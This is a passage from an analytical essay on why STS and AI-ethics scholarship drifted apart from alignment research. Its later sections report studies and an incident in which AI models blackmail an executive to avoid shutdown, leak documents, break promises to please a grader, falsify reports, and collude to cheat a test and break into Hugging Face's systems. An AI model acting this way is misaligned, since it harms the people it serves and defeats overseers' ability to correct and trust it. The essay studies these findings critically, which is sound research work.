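In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of these conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three specialise in AI ethics or security. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. There were almost as many papers in one group as in the other, and fewer than one paper in ten contained both safety and ethics keywords.

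They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined people in the same camp. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the camps counts against each camp, but only once in the total. For every 100 such links there must be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so:

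(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 0.831

If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, the result would have been about 0.5, so the camps are clearly separate. But the calculation has no category for people who work on both subjects, and these "mixed" authors were 51% of the 4,564. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either excluded them or assigned each to a camp, and either choice would probably make the gap look wider. The labels are also based on the authors' own papers, so two people who always write together end up in the same camp.

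In Roytburg and Miller's study, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics camps. The study also claims that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections, but its detailed results are about authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure for authors was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect much of the network whatever their subject, so the result is hardly evidence of a divide. A better test is how many pairs of safety and ethics researchers are within five co-authorships of each other. The share is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, which suggests a real but moderate gap.

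*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that AI ethics grew partly out of STS, but the field also grew out of technical work on biased algorithms. The data from the twelve conferences cover neither the STS journals nor the Alignment Forum. STS scholars also often write books alone, so they could read a great deal of alignment research without appearing on a map of co-authors.

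### What each side publishes

In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed academic writing on existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, in September 2024 and kept 81 of the 233 results after removing duplicates and papers mainly about something else.

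Almost none of the 81 papers discussed the chips, money, companies or politics that AI development depends on. One exception compared runaway AI to the corporate market, which the paper described as a machine that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital. Bareis and colleagues saw little sign of the humanities or social sciences in the rest, and suggested this might be because the critics publish elsewhere.

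So do most alignment researchers, which limits what the review can show. Many of the 81 papers linked the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient, but Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments require neither, so the sample seems to include many people outside the alignment community who write about existential risk. The sample is good evidence that social scientists rarely take part in this discussion in indexed journals, but much weaker evidence of what alignment researchers have read.

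STS scholars do study AI. In *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, Nafus (2026) counted the sessions at the 2025 meeting of 4S in Seattle and found that 329 of 1,389, or 24%, were about AI. She counted by hand, mostly from titles, and left out talks on subjects such as robotics and social media unless AI was clearly the main interest. The themes she noticed included surveillance, automation, the ideology of Silicon Valley and the resources that AI infrastructure consumes.

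Nafus's list doesn't include machine goals, though titles can't show how many speakers mentioned them. She thinks 24% is too much, because work on AI crowds out other subjects. Her count rules out one explanation of the present gap, that STS scholars aren't interested in AI.

The nearest thing to a citation study of the two communities covers AI research as a whole and predates most alignment papers. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a Microsoft database to trace citations back to 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. *evolution of AI*, a summary on the website of Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, adds that the social and behavioural sciences were not keeping up with the volume of AI research.

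Doctoral students in social science at Columbia University considered a citation study of AI safety but decided against it. Their paper, *What holds AI safety together?*, explains that a citation is harder to interpret than a co-authored paper, partly because it may express either approval or disapproval. A citation study of STS and alignment would have the same problem. An STS article that cites Bostrom only as an example of Silicon Valley ideology would count as contact between the two fields, so someone would also have to read the citations.

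### Distrust of autonomy

The communities were already separate in 2008, when Omohundro published his paper on AI drives. The separation therefore can't have started with large grants for alignment research, which date from about 2015, or with the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics, which became prominent in 2023. Both may have widened the gap.

STS's rejection of technological determinism is old enough to have contributed to the separation. By the 1990s, STS scholars had learned to look for the people behind any technology that seemed to act by itself, and Dafoe later found that they used "determinism" mainly to dismiss other people's claims. 4S's *Autonomous systems and their attachments* (2023), a conference panel's call for papers, applies this habit to AI. It lists the existential risks of superintelligence among the questions that technology billionaires like because they "sidestep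 the real politics of AI". It proposes studying AI's "attachments" instead, such as who will pay for its infrastructure and how the world might have to change to accommodate robots.

Those are good questions, but one of them assumes that AI will be less independent than its proponents suggest. That is a prediction about machines, and it needs evidence. Similarly, Bareis and colleagues take descriptions of AI as an autonomous agent to be a sign of determinism, though determinism is a separate matter.

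Some thinking in the alignment community is nevertheless deterministic. In Bristow and colleagues' stereotypes of the two camps, the alignment side thinks that geopolitics and competition partly determine the future, while the ethics side holds developers responsible for what they build. An STS scholar has good reason to object to the claim that a race to build superintelligence is inevitable.

Distrust of determinism probably explains why many STS scholars dismissed the alignment argument once they came across it. It doesn't explain why so few came across it, or why people with no background in STS dismissed it too. Melanie Mitchell, for example, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential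 Risk*).

### Separate careers

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums on the future of humanity and takes a job at an AI company, all within one network of people. The student could do all this without meeting a sociologist. Ahmed and colleagues call the network an "epistemic community", meaning that its members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together.

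Many of the alignment community's funders belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

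The two fields also work at different speeds. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. An STS scholar may spend several years on a book about one laboratory. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years won't wait for that book, and may not think to look for a relevant one from 1987.

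But alignment researchers have also kept their distance from other computer scientists. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the insides of AI models "rediscover" existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that alignment researchers outside universities give for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. One was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Since these researchers don't write even for people in the closest field, they are unlikely to be avoiding sociologists in particular.

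The Columbia students' map shows that the community is now less isolated than this suggests. It covers 200 prominent safety papers with 1,815 authors, and joins more than 95% of them in a single network, with universities near its centre. People who have worked at more than one kind of institution provide many of the connections. The students chose the papers partly from reading lists that the community recommends, so they may have missed work on its edges. The map also doesn't sort academics by department, so a link to a university may only be a link to its computer science department.

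Separate careers seem the best explanation of why the two groups rarely met, and they fit the dates well. Yudkowsky's institute began outside academia in 2000, and the people around it later got enough money to build a complete set of institutions of their own. STS scholars already had theirs. Separate careers don't explain, though, why the two groups so often disagreed when they did meet.

### Neglect of social science

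The alignment community mostly didn't seek out social scientists. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Ethics researchers often use participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects. These methods are almost completely absent from the safety papers, as are methods for understanding and reducing bias. One person sorted all the papers using only their titles and abstracts, so the study could have missed a small amount of such work, but it is unlikely to have missed a large tradition of it.

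The alignment community never entirely neglected social science. In the 2019 article *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, called for people who could run careful experiments on human judgement, because some methods of training AI depend on how well people can judge its answers. That work calls for experimental psychologists, whereas a sociologist might have asked who chooses the judges and what happens to someone who disagrees with them.

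The neglect had some justification in theory. In Omohundro's argument, a chess robot has a reason to prevent its shutdown no matter who built it, so the builder's social position seems to matter little. But alignment researchers also make claims about what companies will build, how governments will react and whether rivals can agree to slow down, which are questions for social science. Much of the early literature relied on economic models or simple assumptions to answer them.

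Ethics researchers complain of disrespect as well as neglect. Bristow and colleagues record that people on the alignment side have called these researchers' concerns "pet issues" or arguments about status. The alignment side complains in turn that critics label its work fearmongering or religion without answering the argument. Both habits make each side less likely to read the other's work.

### Suspicion of hype

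Scholars of technology have seen many promised revolutions fail to arrive, including expert systems, and have learned to discount large claims. Some think critics can spread hype too. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel named this "criti-hype", in which a critic accepts a company's account of how powerful its product is and presents that power as a threat. Nafus calls it a parasitic form of critique.

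Nafus also reports Lucy Suchman's warning against treating AI as one thing, or as a thing at all. Companies use the name for products as different as face recognition and chatbots. Writing about what "AI" will do to humanity makes these products sound like a single force.

From this point of view, a researcher who warns about superintelligence is giving the companies free advertising. In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, then kept building AI. Transformer describes company leaders warning of catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the people who can build the safe version.

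Sales talk can't explain where the alignment argument came from, though, because Good, Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about machines that nobody was selling. Companies also don't always gain from talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who was sceptical of futuristic predictions and argued that AI's present problems deserve full attention. Governments that take extinction seriously may regulate AI companies more strictly, so an executive could have commercial reasons to take either side.

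Calling a warning criti-hype means saying that it exaggerates, and whether that is fair depends on what the machine can do. Scholars are right to discount a warning that relies only on a company's press release, but if it relies on tests by outsiders, they need to look at the tests. Suchman's advice is also useful to alignment researchers, because their argument doesn't apply to most of what companies sell as AI.

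### The ideological critique

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. AI ethics researchers, who might have welcomed a pause, criticised the letter for focusing on speculative dangers and ignoring the harm that AI companies were already doing.

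The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the political side of this criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. People in several of these movements hope that technology will transform the human species. Longtermists hold that protecting the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks, because so many people could live in it. Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most tasks, through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that some of the prejudices of eugenics survive, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

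Part of this history is accurate. Bostrom helped found a transhumanist association in 1998, and Yudkowsky wrote for extropian mailing lists before he began worrying about AI. These origins are relevant to what the community treats as important. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint that most of its members are highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, and that they may therefore underrate dangers that mainly affect other people.

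The alignment side replies that the acronym lumps together different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The second reply is convincing because the chess robot argument has no premise about future generations or improving the species, so someone who rejects longtermism still has to answer it. Torres once took the danger seriously too. In an earlier article, one of the 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, Torres warned that AGI might last only a moment before superintelligence replaced it.

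Lumping these groups together also causes mistakes. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI development to go faster, had listed "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes in a 2023 manifesto. He and Yudkowsky are on opposite sides of one of the sharpest disputes in the field.

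Gebru and Torres end by arguing that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead. Many alignment researchers could accept this proposal, since a person who fears general-purpose agents with unknown goals might well agree for a similar reason.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common complaint against the alignment community is that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. This complaint doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. Researchers had worried for years that misplaced fears about AI would waste resources, but the complaint became much more frequent in 2023.

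Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction claim as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies keep attention on the future and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find the causal claims unproven. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm more simply. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in this conclusion, but the critics still need evidence for the causal links.

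Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives distract the public from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how serious they would be.

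In the first and third experiments, people who read headlines about catastrophe rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing one, on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. The main sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the many tests (p = 0.051). In the third experiment the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could be chance. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

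A LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because five headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage, and a ministry or a foundation could change its priorities while public opinion stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the second point, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that influential policy agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

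The evidence is mixed on whether talk of extinction drew institutions' attention away from AI's present effects. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential danger. In the same week, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that focuses mainly on AI's present effects. None of this shows what officials and donors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

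The belief that one field distracts from another can keep researchers apart even if it is wrong. A researcher who thinks that every grant for alignment is a grant lost to work on bias has little reason to invite an alignment researcher to a workshop. Whether the two fields compete probably depends on what they are competing for. They compete for time at a conference, which has a fixed number of hours, but public concern about one danger from AI may make people more willing to hear about another.

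### Bridging through shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the camps deal with each other. The camps can try to discredit each other, refuse to discuss their differences, share a conference while talking past each other, or look for common ground while being open about what they can't agree on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last, starting with problems that both camps already study and leaving aside the harder tasks of merging communities or reconciling philosophies.

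Roytburg and Miller compared 3,550 papers and found many problems that concern both ethics and safety researchers. Both want to know why a model gives the answer it does. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that someone could use to appeal against an automated decision, while a safety researcher wants to predict and control the model. Both also worry about misleading benchmarks, poor records of training data, malicious use and weak regulation. Roytburg and Miller suggest a joint benchmark that would check whether a model treats groups fairly and resists "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round its safeguards.

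The two literatures may already be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers have grown more similar over time, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. They caution that researchers' use of AI to help them write may be making all papers sound alike. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds conferences for both camps, though Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

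This proposal to start from shared problems is sensible, but it avoids the disagreement over machine agency. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly leave out disputes about the nature of AI and the newer "sociotechnical" work on safety that draws on social science. Bristow and colleagues think one root difference between the camps is how likely they consider uncontrollable AI to be. Two teams could work on a fairness and jailbreak benchmark for years without discussing this difference, and a joint project between safety and ethics researchers need not include anyone from STS.

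STS has an idea that could help. The Columbia students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", the historian Peter Galison's term for a place where groups of scientists exchange results and methods without agreeing on what they mean. Alignment researchers and STS scholars could both work from the record of an AI agent that ran into an obstacle during a long task, and use each other's results without first agreeing on what an agent is. An alignment researcher could rerun the task with a different obstacle to see whether the agent finds another way around. An STS scholar could find out who set the task, who was supposed to be watching, and what they thought the agent was doing.

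## What did STS and media scholars miss?

STS and media studies have good concepts for who built an AI agent, who profits from it and how people see it, but they lack the concept of a machine whose behaviour you can best predict from what it is trying to achieve, whatever anyone thinks of it. If an STS scholar and an alignment researcher both studied the log of an agent that ran into an obstacle, only the alignment researcher would have a concept for what the agent did next.

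### Predicting the next move

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut a warehouse's running costs. The agent first plans to cancel the safety inspections, and a manager blocks it. A historian of the project could explain why the company wanted lower costs, and a media researcher could measure how much the staff trust the agent, but neither could say whether the agent will now try something else, such as postponing the inspections indefinitely. To predict that, the manager has to take Dennett's intentional stance and ask what the agent is aiming at. Anyone can then check the prediction against what the agent does.

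This doesn't require a theory of consciousness, and social scientists already reason this way about organisations. Fourie cites the philosopher Christian List, who defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. List applies the definition to firms, courts and states, because social science could not otherwise make sense of what they do, and he thinks electronic systems could meet it too. The philosopher Velasquez objects that a firm has only "as-if" intentions, since no conscious mind holds them. But a regulator predicting how a bank will respond to a new rule will reason the same way whichever of them is right.

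Winner reasoned this way about NASA's search for a new mission. He and his successors could have extended the idea from organisations to single machines without giving up any of their beliefs about technology and society. For a long time this omission mattered little, because the machines they studied, such as bicycles and photocopiers, did not make plans or revise them. Now that AI models do, researchers have begun to test how the models act when their aims conflict with what people want.

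### Blackmail in a simulated office

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email. It learns from the messages that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair, but nobody tells it to use the affair against him.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail rarer but didn't stop it. The Jerusalem Post reports that models from other companies often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm.

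In a companion scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor. Many did so when the company planned to replace them or had adopted a goal that conflicted with theirs. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict, none leaked anything. This comparison is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the blackmail rates, because it shows that the models leaked documents only when they had something to gain.

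### The grader and the user

Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated "grader" scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One model may learn to get high scores, while another learns to do what its developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two models will act alike, and observers can't tell them apart by watching them work.

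Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one set, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. A matching set reversed the preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. For a style X, they then measured:

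gap = (rate of X when the grader wants X and users don't) − (rate of X when users want X and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users', and a negative gap means the reverse. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that little else would influence the model's choice. For their main results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a model that already uses double quotation marks 95% of the time has little room to use them more.

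The researchers applied the test to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model favored the grader more at later stages, whether the grader's rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of the rivals against each other and left the grader out, the gap changed comparatively little across stages. The model had therefore not simply become more responsive to any document it was given.

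The most striking result concerns honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. This time the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done and leaders wanted honesty | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty and leaders wanted the task done | Gap |
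|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents as it did afterwards, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

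Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified that party, but on three of the four sets of tasks it failed to show that a model trained to please users preferred them to the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

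The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so other models may differ. But in this case, two copies of the late model had the same makers and the same training until the last step, and people chatting with them might not have noticed a difference. A study of users or of company intentions would therefore have missed what was needed to predict which copy would break its promise: what each copy believed the grader wanted.

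### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness, but by mistake this was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and got into some of its private records.

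METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out answers that would have passed. They did not submit them because they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, though OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

This mistake is good evidence that the agents' behaviour depended on aims and beliefs. The scoring that OpenAI actually used can't explain the attack, which makes sense only if the agents were trying to pass and were wrong about what passing required. Some of them also tried to replace the practice programs with easier ones or falsify records of their own activity, and moved on when another approach looked more promising. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and seems to have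 lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

Of 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% needed little persuasion and quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They expected the information to help them and other agents cheat, and they were generally inclined to help one another.

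The scale of the attack is well established, but the investigation's account of the attackers' motives is less secure. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation while restricting it so tightly. The investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the logs. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that about 5% of the attackers also used. METR reports that the log-reading agents made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view, and it can't rule out that they lied.

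One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot". Who should answer for it doesn't depend on whether the agents had goals.

### Scenarios built to produce the result

Critics object that researchers build scenarios in which a model is bound to misbehave. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They conclude that the scenario is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived situation.

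STS and media scholars are right that the 96% blackmail rate is not a forecast of how often models will blackmail people in real offices. Anthropic presented the scenario as a stress test and said it knew of no such case in real use. But the study does show that safety training had not made blackmail impossible, because a single failure is enough to show that, even in a contrived scenario.

The promise-breaking scenario is just as artificial, but the objection is much weaker there. Both copies of the model faced the same scenario, so its pressure can't explain why one broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. Nobody designed the test to produce the attack on Hugging Face, but its impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating, so the incident can't show how often agents with solvable tasks would do the same.

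### Stories about evil machines

The *Thesis Eleven* article that redefined power-seeking attributes the blackmail to patterns in human writing rather than to a motive, and adds that Anthropic's prompt made text about blackmail statistically relevant.

Anthropic has come to a partly similar view. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blames the threats on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It adds that its post-training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better. As The Next Web (2026) summarises the idea, somebody put Claude in a situation typical of these stories, and it acted as the AI in them does.

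This is a plausible account of where the behaviour came from, and the blackmail study can't rule it out, because an AI system fighting its own shutdown is one of the most common plots in science fiction. But a model could also learn an aim from stories, as people do. To tell whether a model is reciting a plot or pursuing an aim, researchers would have to change the situation so that the familiar plot no longer serves the aim, and see whether the model still follows the plot.

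Højmark and colleagues came close to doing this. No well-known story describes a machine using single quotation marks to get a higher score, and both copies of the model had been trained on the same internet text. The documents also described what the grader rewarded, without showing AI models acting on it. The honesty result is a little easier to explain as imitation, because those documents described situations like the one in the test. Even so, the early and late models were given the same documents, and only the late one changed its behaviour dramatically.

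Stories might explain some of the agents' tone at Hugging Face, where one reacted to the discovery of the others with "OH MY GOD!" But they are a poor explanation for several days of technical work that the agents kept revising as their attempts failed.

The failures in Anthropic's later research also look less like science fiction. Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but has found new failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. People do these things in ordinary offices, so imitation could still play a part.

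### Washoe and Nim

Summerfield and colleagues argue more broadly that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers don't share, repeats the mistakes of attempts to teach language to apes. They take the risk of scheming seriously, and they work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a new compound word. A decade later the psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded the sessions, counted the signs, and found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his findings, funders withdrew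 from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues find that researchers studying scheming similarly rely on anecdotes, use too few control conditions, have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and talk too much about what models "know" or "want". Their best example is a widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. In fact, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

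They also show how a threatening scenario can make an ordinary result look alarming. A model instructed both to finish some sums and to shut itself down may respond inconsistently. It might be just as inconsistent if someone told it to recommend one dessert and also mentioned that another was better, but nobody would consider that dangerous.

The comparison applies well to the blackmail rates, since the scenario gave the model heavy cues. It applies less to the leaking scenario, which had a control condition. The grader study, published a year later, addresses most of the criticism the comparison implies, because it has matched conditions, hundreds of trials and a stated measure of what counts as siding with the grader. Højmark and colleagues use a model's "beliefs" to mean something they can change and whose effect on behaviour they can measure.

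The Hugging Face incident is in between. It was not an experiment and had no control group, and AI agents helped select the quotations. Prompting is also a problem, because agents that arrived late received requests and assignments from others. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so many may have been following instructions. That can't explain the behavior of the agents that started it, whose only instructions were to use the specified weakness.

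Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. The comparison is a good reason not to infer from one role how a model will behave in another. But the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face's systems was real whether or not they were playing a role.

Animal researchers also made the opposite mistake. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes how scientists long avoided explaining animal behaviour by beliefs or intentions, partly for fear of anthropomorphism, and later found complex thinking in crows, octopuses and honey bees. Apes may have deserved more credit too. Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* reports a study suggesting that Kanzi, a bonobo who communicated through a keyboard of symbols, could understand pretend actions. Terrace's methods were better than his predecessors', and better tests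 were the way to correct their errors. STS and media scholars were right to distrust talk of machine minds, but they were wrong insofar as they treated that distrust as a reason not to test for machine goals.

### What goal-directed behaviour does not establish

None of this shows that current models have stable goals across tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat siding with the grader as a tendency in a particular kind of situation, not a fixed trait. A model might think about graders when it writes code and about pleasing the user when it chats. Their test also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

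The blackmail study gives a similar reason for caution. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it decided it was a test. This difference is worrying for anyone who relies on tests, but it also means the behaviour depended heavily on how the model interpreted the situation. Each run was also short, covering only an afternoon of email.

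The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days, but they were trying to pass a test, and METR did not investigate whether they would have behaved similarly elsewhere. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to get information for the others. Other agents pressured some of them to do it. This fits badly with the simplest version of instrumental convergence, in which each agent protects its own ability to reach its own goal. The volunteers may have cared about the group's success or been doing what another agent asked.

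To tell whether a model has a lasting goal, researchers would have to follow it through unrelated tasks, with different instructions and no shared messages, and see whether its choices kept serving the same end. The agents in July did not all make the same choices even on one task. The LessWrong version of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, describes an agent that worked out what the others were doing to Hugging Face, judged it malicious and refused to take part.

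## Does calling a machine an agent hide who is responsible?

Someone could accept that AI models pursue aims and still object to calling them agents, on the moral ground that the word lets the people who build and own them escape blame. Air Canada tried to escape blame in a similar way. In 2022 its chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested in effect to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay.

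STS scholars had worried about this kind of excuse for thirty years, and many of them press this objection harder than any other.

### Fetuses and weapons

The sociologist Monica Casper made an early version of the argument in 1994, in a criticism of actor-network theory. She had studied experimental surgery on fetuses, in which doctors treated the fetus as a patient in its own right. That made it easier to overlook the pregnant woman, although the surgeons had to operate on her too. Casper concluded that deciding what counts as an agent is a political act. In Timaite and Castelle's summary, she warned that crediting nonhumans with agency may deflect attention from human power and accountability.

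Later versions of the argument concern the disappearance of the person who caused the harm, rather than the person at risk, as in Casper's example. Lucy Suchman and the philosopher of technology Jutta Weber applied the argument to weapons in 2016. The US Defense Department had defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Suchman and Weber saw autonomy as an effect of how people and machines are joined together, rather than a capacity inside the weapon. That arrangement includes the work of those who decide what counts as a target and when to launch. Unlike Callon, they wanted to keep the differences between humans and machines in view, so that people would remain answerable for killing.

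This is a good way to find everyone who contributed to an attack, but it can dilute blame. If agency is spread across programmers, officers, sensors and suppliers, the people involved can each blame the rest. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands" in 1996. A commander also needs to know what the weapon will do after launch, which depends partly on the weapon.

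### Arming the chess robot

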